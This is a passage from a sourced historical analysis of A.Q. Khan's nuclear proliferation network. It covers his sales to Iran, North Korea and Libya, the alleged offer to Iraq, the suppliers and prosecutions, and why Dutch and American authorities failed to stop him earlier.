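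Iran said the network reopened the trade in 1993 by approaching an Iranian company. The company had no connection with Iran's atomic energy organisation, which learned of the offer in 1994, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation*. The IAEA could not confirm that the network had made the first approach. The agency's head of safeguards told its board in March 2005 that the goods were 500 sets of P-1 components, and that Iran had handed over shipping papers for two consignments, one in 1994 and one in 1995 (*Statement by Deputy Director General Goldschmidt*). The inspectors concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of the components, but the network delivered them to Iran.

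B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who became Khan's chief lieutenant, told the Malaysian police about what was probably the same sale. He said Khan had asked him to send two containers of used centrifuge units from Pakistan to Iran through Dubai. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases, according to the police report reproduced by Iran Watch. If the containers held all 500 sets, Iran paid about $6,000 per machine. Laufer links the payment to P-2 parts instead, but as of 2007 the IAEA had no credible evidence that Iran had acquired any P-2 machines or components in those years.

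Albright and Hinderstein think the 500 machines were either retired from Pakistan's programme or made under contract for the network. Together, they could have produced enough weapon-grade uranium for about a quarter of a bomb a year. Traces of highly enriched uranium on Iran's equipment suggest that at least some of the parts had been used in Pakistan. Iran said the parts were already contaminated when it bought them, and Clary reports that the IAEA suspected a Pakistani source for the most highly enriched traces. Iran International's *No doubt Iran wants nuclear bomb, Putin told Bush in 2001* reports that President Vladimir Putin passed on the same conclusion, second-hand, to President George W. Bush in September 2005.

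Iran got poor value from the network. Its centrifuges kept crashing, and it blamed the quality of the parts. Between 1996 and 1999 its officials met the intermediaries up to ten times to discuss the bad components and ask for technical help. At a meeting in Dubai in 1996, the network gave Iran a full set of P-2 drawings as compensation, which network members confirmed. In 2005 Iran had told inspectors that nobody discussed the P-2 at the meetings in those years, so its account of such details needs outside support. Iran says it tested P-1 machines successfully only at the end of the 1990s, more than ten years after it received the first drawings. The package had lacked much of the tacit knowledge needed to build and run them.

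Khan was never Iran's only source. Iran bought some of the items listed in the 1987 offer directly from other suppliers. At the end of the 1990s, after deciding to build an enrichment plant, it increased its foreign purchases of vacuum equipment, special steel and high-strength aluminium. Iranian workshops, most of them owned by military industries, then made the centrifuge components.

In 2002 Iran's atomic energy organisation hired a private Iranian company to make a modified P-2 centrifuge. The company's owner found most of what he needed in Iran, but had to go abroad for magnets, bearings and oils. He bought 150 magnets, but when he tried to order tens of thousands more, the suppliers cancelled. Iran ended the contract in March 2003. By then it could design and make much of a centrifuge itself, but foreign suppliers could still refuse to sell it the items it had to import.

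### The offer to Iraq

The evidence for Khan's offer to Iraq comes mainly from a few Iraqi papers. UN inspectors found them in 1995 at the farm of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, after Kamel defected. In a one-page memo dated 6 October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Iraq's intelligence service told the nuclear weapons programme about a visitor who claimed to represent Khan.

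Under the terms Albright and Hinderstein describe, Khan would supply designs for a nuclear weapon and help Iraq enrich uranium and build the bomb. He would obtain materials from Western Europe through a company he owned in Dubai. Khan could not come in person because of the crisis over Kuwait, but the visitor suggested a meeting in Greece with an intermediary the Iraqis trusted. The intelligence officers thought the motive was money.

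Iraq's weapons scientists suspected a sting, since Pakistan was an American ally. They advised the intelligence service to ask for a sample, and Iraqi officials later told inspectors that they never received one. Iraq may not have firmly refused the offer. The Gulf War began three months after the memo, and Albright and Hinderstein think the Iraqis may have run out of time.

Khan and the Pakistani government both denied making the offer. The IAEA was still investigating when its inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and it never established whether the memo was authentic. Even a genuine memo would prove only that somebody had used Khan's name. But the terms closely resemble what the network sold to Libya about a decade later, including a bomb design and European goods sent through Dubai. A forger working before 1995 is unlikely to have guessed these terms, so the offer is much easier to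 believe now than when the inspectors found the memo.

The network reportedly also made offers to Syria and Egypt. Egypt apparently declined, and Pakistani investigators reportedly found that Khan's middlemen had approached Syria but supplied nothing. Khan's visits to 18 countries between 1997 and 2003 have encouraged speculation about other customers, but travel alone is poor evidence of a sale.

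### North Korea

Pakistan was already buying missile technology from North Korea when the nuclear trade began. The two countries started cooperating on missiles in 1992, and Khan's laboratory adapted a North Korean design to make the Ghauri missile. Khan visited North Korea at least 13 times before 2004, according to Laufer. It is much harder to establish what nuclear goods he supplied. North Korea denied having a centrifuge programme at the time, and the IAEA was not actively investigating the help Khan gave it, so nobody could check this deal the way inspectors had checked the sales to Iran.

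Most accounts date the first transfers to about 1997, a date that came from private briefings by Pakistani officials. One official involved in the Khan investigation said that North Korea had ordered P-1 components from 1997 to 2000. Pakistan publicly denied that any nuclear technology had gone to North Korea, although Laufer also cites a government claim that transfers stopped in 2001.

Estimates of what Khan sent North Korea vary widely. In a signed statement, he reportedly admitted to sending "old and discarded" centrifuges, drawings, technical data and some uranium gas. In 2005, Albright and Hinderstein thought that North Korea had received designs, a few sample machines and lists of possible suppliers. Musharraf later put the number of centrifuges at about two dozen. The Congressional Research Service also repeats a 2002 press report of 2,000 to 3,000 rotors, the spinning part of the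 machine. That would have been enough for a substantial plant and is far more than Khan admitted. The smaller figures also fit better with North Korea's own procurement.

In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea had begun seeking centrifuge materials in large quantities in 2001 and had obtained equipment for feeding uranium into a plant and taking it out. North Korea apparently looked for supplies in China, Japan, Russia and Europe as well as Pakistan. In April 2003 German authorities intercepted a ship in the Suez Canal carrying a large cargo of strong aluminium tubes to North Korea. According to Laufer, their specifications suggested they were for the outer casings of P-2 centrifuges. The shipment is some of the best evidence about the deal because it doesn't depend on Khan or on Pakistan's investigators. If the tubes were for casings, North Korea had the P-2 design by 2003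 and was using it to build machines in quantity.

In 1996 Pakistan was short of foreign currency, and many analysts think it traded centrifuges for North Korean missile technology. Musharraf denied this and said Pakistan had paid in money. In the summer of 2001, American satellites photographed missile parts being loaded onto a Pakistani cargo plane near Pyongyang. Intelligence services assumed this was part of a swap, but the pictures could not show what Pakistan had given in return.

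Clary doubts that Pakistan had much reason for such a swap. By 1997 it had better Chinese missiles, and with a defence budget of nearly $3 billion it could probably have paid in cash. These are fair objections to the idea of a national bargain, but they are less persuasive when applied to Khan's laboratory, which was responsible for the Ghauri and wanted it to succeed whatever other missiles Pakistan had.

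### The case that Khan acted alone

In his televised confession of February 2004, Khan said the government had never authorised his sales. The Bush administration said publicly that it had no evidence that Pakistan's top officials had approved of the sales or been complicit in them. Each statement is weak evidence by itself, because Khan was in custody and received a pardon the next day, and Washington needed Musharraf's help against al-Qaeda.

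Clary argues more convincingly from how the state supervised its nuclear laboratories. Four agencies vetted people entering the nuclear establishment but left each organisation to screen its own top officials, so Khan in effect vouched for himself and his closest deputies. The government put military officers close to retirement in charge of security at his laboratory, and some hoped he would give them work afterwards. Officials had built the programme for secrecy and results, and Khan had produced results. They didn't look into his fortune even after he bought a hotel in West Africa and named it after his wife.

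Clary also asks what Pakistan would have gained. Its relations with Iran had often been poor, and Khan's earnings were small compared with the risk to the country. In 2004 Clary thought that the evidence was contradictory and that neither explanation fully made sense. But his thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications* (2005), concludes that Khan was "largely a rogue actor outside of state oversight". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the thesis absolved Pakistan and quoted its statement that there was "no proof" that the state knew of the transfers.

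The thesis presents new information about how Pakistan managed its laboratories, and one of Clary's advisers, Feroz Hassan Khan, was well placed to know about this. He is a retired Pakistani brigadier and a former director in the Strategic Plans Division, according to the biographical note to his *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*. That division was one of the four vetting agencies. An adviser with that background could be expected to know more about failures of supervision than about secret approvals, or at least to be freer to discuss the failures, though his connection is no reason to dismiss Clary's findings.

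Khan was weakly supervised, so he could have sold centrifuges without the government's knowledge. Weak supervision would also have suited a general who wanted a deal done without a record. Looking at each customer separately helps to decide between these possibilities.

### General Beg and the sales to Iran

Suspicion about nuclear help to Iran has centred on General Mirza Aslam Beg, Pakistan's army chief from 1988 to 1991. The Congressional Research Service has collected testimony about him. An American assistant defence secretary recalled Beg telling him in January 1990 that Pakistan might have to share nuclear technology with Iran if it did not get adequate American support. Robert Oakley, a former American ambassador, said that in 1991 Beg described an understanding with the head of Iran's Revolutionary Guards to trade Pakistani nuclear help for conventional weapons and oil. An aide to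 Nawaz Sharif, then prime minister, said Beg approached him that year with a proposal to sell nuclear technology.

Beg denies all of it, but three people remembered similar conversations. That is fairly strong evidence that he favoured a deal, though not that he arranged one. Clary's main objection to blaming Beg is that the trade with Iran began in 1987, when General Zia ul-Haq still ruled Pakistan, and continued after Beg had retired. These dates count against Beg having arranged the whole trade, but he could still have arranged the shipments of 1989 to 1991, which Pakistan acknowledges and which fall within his time as army chief.

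Suspicion also fell on General Imtiaz, defence adviser to Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto from 1988 to 1990, who reportedly pressed Khan to send outdated P-1 machines to Iran. Beg said that Bhutto had been the ultimate authority over the nuclear programme. Bhutto said that Khan could not have acted alone, and that as prime minister she had turned down several requests from officers and scientists to export nuclear technology. Beg and Bhutto each had a reason to blame the other, but if her account is true, some officers were asking permission to export nuclear technology when Khan was already doing so.

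The second Iranian deal looks more like private business. It involved cash in briefcases, an unlikely way for one government to pay another. Iran also allegedly sent millions of dollars to foreign bank accounts held by Khan and Mohammed Farooq, a senior colleague at the laboratory. No comparable testimony links an army chief to the 1994 and 1995 shipments.

### The army and North Korea

Albright and Hinderstein judge that, of the three customers Khan admitted selling to, North Korea is the one Islamabad is most likely to have known about. The armed forces stood to gain from the deal. Military staff from the laboratory also travelled with Khan, and they could have helped move nuclear goods because the defence ministry was exempt from export controls.

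However, missile cooperation would account for nearly all of this. Khan's laboratory was building a North Korean missile, so the military had a legitimate reason to send officers with him to Pyongyang and to fly cargo planes there. The presence of those officers and planes shows that the army had every opportunity to find out about the centrifuges, but not that anyone told the army chief what else was on board.

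Khan reportedly told a friend and a senior investigator that Musharraf and two earlier army chiefs had known about and approved his help to North Korea. One of those earlier chiefs, General Jehangir Karamat, reportedly made a secret visit to Pyongyang in December 1997, close to the date usually given for the first transfers. Karamat, who became Pakistan's ambassador to Washington in 2004, said he had never been to North Korea and had known nothing about the nuclear trade.

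Khan and Karamat contradict each other, and both had a strong stake in their accounts. Khan also contradicted himself, since he took full responsibility in public. Proof of the visit would damage Karamat's denial, though Clary points out that an army chief might have gone to discuss conventional arms. The length of the trade and how closely it ran alongside a military programme are stronger evidence of official knowledge. It seems likely that some senior officers knew centrifuges were going to North Korea, and quite possible that they approved, but no document or independent witness settles the question.

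In an advertisement from the same period, which Laufer dates to 1999, the Pakistani government published procedures for exporting nuclear equipment and listed gas centrifuges among the goods. The laboratory had its own sales material, reportedly including a drawing of a mushroom cloud. Pakistan had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its government was free to issue such a notice. The government's advertisement is evidence against the claim that Khan alone thought of selling enrichment technology. But it described an open licensing procedure, and a government that had secretly authorised Khan's deals would have been unwise to draw attention to the subject. Officials probably saw centrifuge exports as something to regulate and had not ruled them out.

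### Khan's removal in 2001

American officials raised suspicions about Khan's laboratory with Pakistan in 2000. They kept the warnings vague to protect their sources, according to *Dawn*, and Musharraf later said that the warnings had not been specific enough to act on. He nevertheless forced Khan to retire from the laboratory in March 2001, and later admitted that suspected proliferation was a critical factor. Retired officers told the *Los Angeles Times* that Musharraf was tired of Khan's meetings with "suspicious men" in Dubai but did not know how far the trade went.

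Musharraf gave Khan a farewell dinner, praised him lavishly, appointed him a special adviser and let him go on travelling. His caution was understandable, because Khan was a national hero and Musharraf's hold on power was new. But from 2001 at the latest, Pakistan's ruler had reason to think that Khan was selling nuclear technology, and he didn't investigate properly until late 2003. Whatever the earlier army chiefs knew, Musharraf at the very least failed to act on a serious suspicion.

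James Lawler, the former CIA officer who led the operation against the network, has suggested an explanation between the two usual ones. ETV Bharat's *Ex-CIA Officer Says Pakistani Generals Were On AQ Khan's Payroll* (2025) reports an interview in which he said that Khan had been paying "certain Pakistani generals and leaders", but that this did not make the sales official policy. He did not name them. Bribery would explain why officers helped Khan or looked away, and why the state seemed to gain so little from some of the deals. Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025) covers Lawler's account of Musharraf's fury when the CIA director, George Tenet, showed him the evidence. Musharraf may have been angry because Khan had deceived him, or because the Americans now had proof.

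Outsiders could not question Khan directly. The IAEA could send him only written questions, and Pakistan never published his confession. In the same 2005 conversation with Putin, Bush said he kept asking Musharraf what Khan and his associates had told their interrogators. "Either he's getting nothing, or he's not being forthcoming," he said, according to Firstpost. The National Security Archive obtained the transcript through a lawsuit in December 2025. Bush's private doubts went well beyond his administration's public statements.

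State approval is hardest to believe in the case of Libya. Clary could find no strategic reason for Pakistan to arm Libya, and he thought payments of $50 million to $100 million were too small to justify the danger to Pakistan. Libya was nevertheless the network's largest customer, and parts continued to reach it for more than two years after Khan lost control of his laboratory.

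## What did Libya order, and how was the order filled?

Khan's earliest known offer of centrifuges went to Libya. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes a meeting in January 1984 at which he offered to sell the technology to a senior Libyan official. The official thought Libya lacked the scientists and industry for it, and Libya turned him down. This was three years before the deal with Iran and probably before Khan's laboratory had much surplus, so he is unlikely to have made the offer to get rid of old machines.

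Talks resumed in 1989, and in January 1991 Libya received some P-1 drawings and components. Its officials decided they had overpaid. A UN embargo then blocked the rest of the deal in 1992, and much of the equipment stayed in Dubai, where the network later found an Iranian buyer for some of it. Libya left this episode out of the history it gave inspectors in December 2003. The IAEA learnt of it from members of the network in 2007.

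Libya went back to Khan in 1995. Two years later it received 20 assembled P-1 machines and parts for 200 more. According to Dawn, which summarised a 2004 report by Albright's Institute for Science and International Security, the 20 came from machines Pakistan had retired, and workshops elsewhere made at least some of the other parts. In September 2000 two sample P-2 machines arrived, one unfit for use with uranium gas. Libya then ordered 5,000 P-2 machines and later raised the order to 10,000. The order included the pipes, pumps, electrical drives and other equipment needed to run the machines as a plant.

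Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year, or roughly one for every 1,000 machines. They rated Iran's 500 P-1 machines at a quarter of a bomb a year, so they evidently counted one P-2 as two P-1s. By the same measure, Libya's first 220 machines would have taken about nine years to produce enough for one bomb, so it was the P-2 order that made the Libyan programme dangerous.

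The usual estimates of the price are $100 million and $200 million. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* gives the lower figure as the value of what the network sold Libya over ten years. For 10,000 machines, the estimates work out to $10,000 and $20,000 each, including the rest of the plant. Iran had paid about $6,000 for each used P-1, without a plant.

### The uranium and the bomb design

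A centrifuge plant enriches uranium in the form of uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when heated. Libya had plenty of uranium, having imported 2,263 tonnes of ore concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981, but it could not turn the concentrate into hexafluoride. It bought a conversion plant from a Japanese company in 1986. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (May 2004) records that the plant came without instructions and without the section for making hexafluoride.

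Libya therefore depended on the network for this as well. The network agreed to supply 20 tonnes but delivered only three cylinders: two small ones in September 2000 and a large one, holding about 1.6 tonnes, in February 2001.

Investigators have not established where the uranium came from. The Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) reports Tahir's recollection that Khan told him in about 2001 about uranium being flown from Pakistan to Libya. The police called it enriched uranium. If they meant these cylinders, they were wrong, because the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (August 2004) reports natural uranium in the large cylinder and one of the small ones, and depleted uranium in the other. The date is plausible because Khan kept control of his laboratory until March 2001, but Tahir's account is secondhand.

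The other suspect is North Korea. An IAEA official told the Arms Control Association that the agency had "uncorroborated information", but no proof, that North Korea might have supplied Libya with nuclear material. Libya denied buying the gas there, according to diplomats cited by the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder. By 2008 the IAEA had traced the cylinders' route, but the impurities in the uranium did not match any other material in its records. Neither claim is well supported.

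In late 2001 or early 2002, the network also gave Libya Chinese plans for a nuclear weapon. According to Albright and Hinderstein, the papers included dated, handwritten English notes from lectures by named Chinese weapons experts. The note-takers mocked Munir Khan's rival programme, which suggests they worked for A.Q. Khan. The warhead was too large for Libya's Scud missiles.

Libya said it had done nothing with the documents and had not checked whether they were credible. The IAEA called this surprising in a country that was spending so much on enrichment, but its inspectors visited Libyan institutes, universities and military workshops and found no sign of work on a weapon.

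### Dividing up the work

Tahir ran the supply side. His family's company in Dubai had sold air conditioners to Khan's laboratory in the 1980s, and through that business he met Khan's European middlemen. For the Libyan order, he and the others spread the work among about half a dozen main workshops, choosing them according to the materials and machines each part required. The IAEA lists 13 countries that were home to firms or people who made or shipped goods for Libya, including Japan, South Korea and Liechtenstein.

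A workshop typically imported its metal or sub-components, made its parts and sent them to Dubai with an end-user certificate that named a false user. The network repacked the parts there and shipped them to Libya. Albright and Hinderstein write that Dubai's free zone had few meaningful controls and that most of the items later found in Libya had passed through it, some more than once.

The best-known workshop was Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, near Kuala Lumpur. It had about 30 permanent staff and normally made parts for vehicles and machinery. Tahir first considered having the centrifuge parts made in Turkey, then took the work to SCOPE, describing it as oil and gas business. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German metal dealer and machined it into stationary parts for the centrifuges. It sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December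 2002 and August 2003.

Three members of a Swiss family, the Tinners, supplied expertise and equipment. Friedrich Tinner, an engineer who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, made some components himself and had European companies make others. His son Marco owned a firm that supplied some of SCOPE's machines. Another son, Urs, worked at SCOPE as its technical consultant from April 2002 and supervised production.

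Workshops in Turkey assembled the motors and the electrical equipment that drove them, using sub-components from Europe and elsewhere. Relying on Tahir's account, the Malaysian police named two Turkish suppliers, one of them a former Siemens employee.

The South African branch began at a dinner in Dubai in late 1999. According to the Los Angeles Times, which drew on court papers and interviews, Tahir offered Gerhard Wisser, a German-born engineer, $1 million if he found a company to build a system of pipes. Another guest was Gotthard Lerch, a German who had supplied vacuum pumps to Pakistan in the 1980s. Lerch was to check the drawings before they went to South Africa. Wisser gave the job to an old acquaintance, Johan Meyer, who had worked in South Africa's own enrichment programme and owned an engineering firm called Tradefin.

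Tradefin spent three years on a two-storey steel system for feeding uranium gas into centrifuges and drawing it out. The drawings from Pakistan were so poor that Wisser lent Meyer one of his engineers, Daniel Geiges, to correct them. Two men who said they were Egyptians spent a week inspecting the finished system in May 2003. Meyer's staff then took it apart and packed it into 11 containers, in order of reassembly, to wait for a delivery address. The containers were still there when police raided the factory in September 2004. A South African official valued the equipment at about $33 million, a third of the lower estimate for everything Libya bought.

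Sources disagree about how large a plant this system could serve. The Los Angeles Times, citing drawings and affidavits, reports 1,000 centrifuges. But Libyan engineers told the IAEA that on a training visit to "another African country", presumably South Africa, they had studied a complete set of equipment for 10,000. The newspaper also reports that the plant could have made enough uranium for several bombs a year, which is more than 1,000 centrifuges could produce by Albright and Hinderstein's estimate. Tradefin may have built the first section of a larger plant, though neither source describes it that way.

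Libya also ordered a factory, code-named Workshop 1001, to make replacement centrifuges and eventually additional ones. Most of its machines came from or through Spain and Italy. Tahir told the police that Peter Griffin, a British businessman and long-time supplier to Pakistan, had drawn up the plans, supplied a lathe and an Italian furnace, and twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain for training. Shipping records support part of his account. Gulf Technical Industries, the Dubai company Griffin had founded, sent Tradefin a lathe suitable for making centrifuge rotors in late 2000 and took it back in December 2001. American officials later found the lathe in Libya.

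### Counting the parts

A P-2 machine has about 100 different components, so 10,000 machines would need roughly a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein credit SCOPE with 15 per cent of the total, or about 150,000 parts. But SCOPE's contract is commonly described as 25,000 parts for $13 million, which would be 2.5 per cent of the total.

The smaller number probably refers to the cargo seized at Taranto in October 2003. The Malaysian police list nine kinds of SCOPE part from that cargo, and the quantities add up to 25,442. The police also put the value of SCOPE's order at 13 million ringgit, then about $3.4 million.

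The 15 per cent, by contrast, seems to describe what the network wanted SCOPE to make. Dawn reports a contract for 14 kinds of component that covered "up to about 15 per cent" of what the network sought for Libya. One component of each kind for each of 10,000 machines would be 140,000 parts, or 14 per cent of a million. SCOPE also bought 300 tonnes of aluminium, which suggests an order much larger than the seized cargo. That would be nearly 12 kilograms per part for 25,442 parts, but 2 kilograms per part for 150,000.

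The price is harder to reconcile with the larger number, because $3.4 million for 150,000 parts is about $23 each, which seems low for precision work. SCOPE may have delivered only part of the order by August 2003. Three of the nine kinds of seized part numbered exactly 2,208 each, which suggests a batch for about 2,200 machines, or just over a fifth of the 10,000.

### Who knew, and what happened to them

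Tahir said he knew what he was selling. Malaysia arrested him in May 2004 under its Internal Security Act and released him in 2008. The act allowed detention without trial, according to Malaysiakini's *Japans nuclear trail leads to Malaysia*.

SCOPE's managers said they believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and the police accepted this. Some evidence supports their story. Malaysian nuclear experts who looked at photographs of the seized parts could not say for certain that they belonged to a centrifuge. Urs Tinner took back his drawings after each job and erased the copies on the company's computer, telling staff that he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he took the computer's hard disk and his personnel file.

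But the case was awkward for the police to judge, because the prime minister's son controlled SCOPE's parent company. Tahir reportedly said later that senior figures there had known where the parts were going, but the company denied this. The United States imposed sanctions on the parent company's chief executive in 2009 and lifted them in 2011. The police also said that the aluminium was not controlled. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* states that some of the goods in this supply chain were on international dual-use lists.

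The Tinners' case took eight years. Swiss prosecutors opened it in October 2004 and filed charges in December 2011. *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011), from the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland, accuses the three men of aiding the nuclear weapons programme of "an unknown state". Swissinfo reported that they had long maintained their innocence and said they had spied on the network for the CIA. Albright and Rietz write in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case* that the family turned against the network in 2003 and did work for the agency. The CIA connection damaged the prosecution. In 2007 the Swiss government cancelled an investigation into the family's work for the CIA and destroyed key evidence, according to the Arms Control Association.

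All three pleaded guilty under a bargain that the court accepted in September 2012. According to Space Daily, Urs received 50 months, Marco 41 months and their father a suspended 24 months. The brothers had already spent years in detention, so nobody went back to prison. Albright said in the Southeast Missourian's *Court finds 3 Swiss guilty of aiding nuclear ring* that the people who had helped the CIA had served the most time.

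In South Africa, Meyer admitted knowing that he was building equipment for an enrichment plant, though his lawyer said he did not know it was for Libya. Prosecutors dropped the charges against him in return for his evidence. Wisser and Geiges said they had thought the system was for water purification. Wisser also told police that Tahir had called it piping for a refinery, and that he "couldn't quite believe it, but left it at that."

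A magistrate doubted their story because Wisser had experience in the nuclear industry. Wisser had also urged Meyer to melt down the equipment and burn the drawings, which counts against the story. In September 2007, Wisser, his company and Geiges signed a plea and sentence agreement. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Libya* (2010) lists the agreement as a source.

Geiges had by then explained himself to the journalist Steve Coll, whom Perkovich (2006) quotes at length in *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network*. Geiges was three years from retirement and felt he could either do the job or go to the authorities and risk his post and part of his pension. He would not have faced that choice if he had believed he was working on a water plant. He also argued that a plant making one bomb a year would need two centuries to catch up with Israel.

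Swiss police arrested Lerch in November 2004 on a German warrant that accused him of taking $4.25 million to help Libya's weapons programme. Griffin and his son Paul, who had taken over the Dubai company, denied any dealings with Libya or nuclear equipment, and neither faced charges at the time. Griffin was more open about Pakistan, and told Coll that the world would be safer if every country had "a big stick".

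### Why Libya had no working plant

Libya received large quantities of P-2 parts from December 2002, but never the rotating parts, which are the hardest to make. The network had trouble finding anyone who could make them. SCOPE lacked the skill. Tradefin tried and gave up, which Meyer's lawyer said was because it could not get the special steel in South Africa. Workshop 1001, the least experienced workshop, might have had to make the rotors in the end.

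Most of what arrived was never unpacked. In January 2004 inspectors found the P-2 components still in unopened boxes. Swiss prosecutors had evidence that the Tinners had tampered with parts meant for Libya so that they would not work properly. Libya never got far enough with the P-2 to discover this, so the sabotage cannot explain why Libya had no plant.

The P-1 machines are a better test of what Libya could do, because 20 of them arrived assembled. Libya's engineers still needed about three years to run a single machine successfully, in October 2000. They then began installing three small cascades with 92 machines in all. None of the cascades was complete when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons in April 2002. Libya said it had never put uranium into any of the machines.

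Libya had bought drawings and hardware but lacked the tacit knowledge to use them, and its inexperience was an old problem. A foreign expert had worked with Libyan technicians from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing a centrifuge that ran. The network did provide training, at sites in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Middle East. *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related*, which uses material from the Swiss prosecution, describes extensive technical data and instruction from a Swiss family. But the courses the IAEA lists were in supporting skills such as welding, gas handling and computer-controlled machining. Libya said nobody had given its staff practical training in assembling or operating a centrifuge.

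Albright and Hinderstein thought that Libya could have assembled the plant in about four or five years if it had persisted and nobody had exposed the network. The network had promised continuing technical help. That estimate seems optimistic. Three years after the sample P-2 machines arrived, the network still had no source of rotors and had delivered less than a tenth of the uranium gas. Libya had not yet completed a cascade of the simpler machines.

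## Why was Khan not stopped before 2003?

Governments had reason to suspect Khan long before he sold anything. Dutch officials took him off centrifuge work in October 1975, a Dutch court sentenced him to prison in 1983, and American intelligence followed his buying throughout the 1980s. There are three common explanations for why nobody stopped him. Governments may have cared more about other things, mainly Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Their intelligence services may have preferred watching him to arresting him. Or analysts may have been so used to seeing Khan as a buyer that they didn't notice when he began selling. Each explanation fits some years much better than others.

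### Veerman's warnings

Accounts differ on when the Dutch became suspicious. Laufer writes that their security service, the BVD, began monitoring Khan soon after he joined FDO in 1972, because he was asking for technical information unrelated to his work. But *Part 1* (2021), an archive's summary of a British government file, dates the first concerns to 1975. Both could be right if the early monitoring, like the BVD's vetting of Khan, found nothing.

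In 1975 staff at the Almelo plant caught Khan reading secret documents that nobody had asked him to translate, according to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*. The BVD opened an inquiry and learnt from his neighbours that a black Mercedes with diplomatic plates often came to his house. Khan left for Pakistan before the inquiry went further.

Frits Veerman, the colleague who later refused to hand over Khan's papers, was a technical photographer at FDO. He said Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. The Dutch interior ministry's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021) reconstructs how Veerman then reported his suspicions. He telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously twice in 1975 and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. The ministry could not establish whether he gave Khan's name. In 1976 he raised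 the matter with his manager during a car journey, but only in general terms, because the manager got on well with Khan. He gave a full account to the parent company's directors and a BVD officer on 9 September 1976, nearly nine months after Khan had left.

Veerman told the police in 1980 that he had warned his superiors while Khan still worked at FDO. The anonymous calls partly support his account, but the Dutch investigation of 1979 dated his warning to September 1976. The Dutch ignored his detailed warning, which came too late to prevent the theft but two months before the Dutch firm VDT began shipping tubes to Pakistan.

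FDO had little interest in pursuing the matter because it was itself trading with Khan. In mid-1977 Veerman showed its management a letter in which Khan asked him to photograph secret items. According to the BVD's notes of a later interview, someone at the company told him to burn the letter because it would be dangerous for FDO if the police got it. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The BVD did not interview him again until July 1979. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority eventually found it plausible that he had lost his job because of his reports, as the interior minister acknowledged in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Raak (SP)* (2020).

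### The Dutch court case

Dutch ministers defended their predecessors in a January 2006 debate in the lower house of parliament. The justice minister, Piet Hein Donner, said that a limited inquiry in 1975 had found no grounds for action and that suspicion alone could not support a prosecution. The evidence became firm only in 1979, when Pakistan's enrichment project came to light. An opposition MP, Farah Karimi, replied that officials had known enough to act in the mid-1970s but had done so only after a German television crew reported the story.

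Donner's argument is reasonable for a criminal charge, but the government could have warned its partners in Urenco without enough evidence for a court. In January 1980 the British MP Tam Dalyell asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had taken four years to tell Britain. According to Hansard (1980), she answered that the Dutch investigators had examined how far officials in The Hague had understood the significance of Khan's activities, but she would not discuss their findings.

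The economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, gave a weaker defence in the 2006 debate. He said that nobody had regarded centrifuge technology as a proliferation threat until the early 1970s, but fear of proliferation was the reason for the 1960 secrecy agreement. It is more plausible that officials didn't yet think of Pakistan as a country that might build a bomb. The British file suggests that this view was still possible in the mid to late 1970s.

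The Dutch government sent parliament an edited report on the Khan affair in February 1980 (Hansard, 1980). The investigators could not prove beyond doubt that Khan took secret data or passed it on, but they thought it plausible that Pakistan had gained from him (Kernenergie in Nederland, *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*). The government released the underlying report only in December 2005 (Bos working group, *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*, 2005).

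Prosecutors therefore brought a narrow case. They tried Khan over two letters asking a former colleague for details of centrifuge components, according to the Dutch Campaign Against Arms Trade's *More advanced Dutch Urenco nuclear technology leaked to Pakistan, Iran and Libya* (2005). On 14 November 1983, an Amsterdam court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because the summons had gone to the wrong address.

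Donner said the authorities considered a second trial and closed the case in 1986. Pakistan would not extradite Khan, and nobody knew where to send a new summons. Still, the Dutch Campaign Against Arms Trade, citing a radio investigation, reports that Khan visited the Netherlands several times after 1975, at least once with the approval of the head of the BVD.

### Did the CIA ask the Dutch to let him go?

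Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, gave a different explanation in August 2005. According to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*, he told Dutch radio that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the agency could follow him and learn more. He said the Dutch had backed off again at the CIA's request after the appeal. Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) dates the two occasions to 1975 and 1986. Laufer also lists two American interventions but places them in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Khan was living in Pakistan. The State Department would not discuss events "long in the past", according to Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report*.

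The account of the 1975 request is hard to believe. In March 1978 the State Department told Britain it had no information about any centrifuge work in Pakistan. Its secret telegrams on Pakistani buying from late that year do not name Khan, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*. The CIA may have kept what it knew from the diplomats. But if it let Khan go in order to follow him, it learned very little in the first two years.

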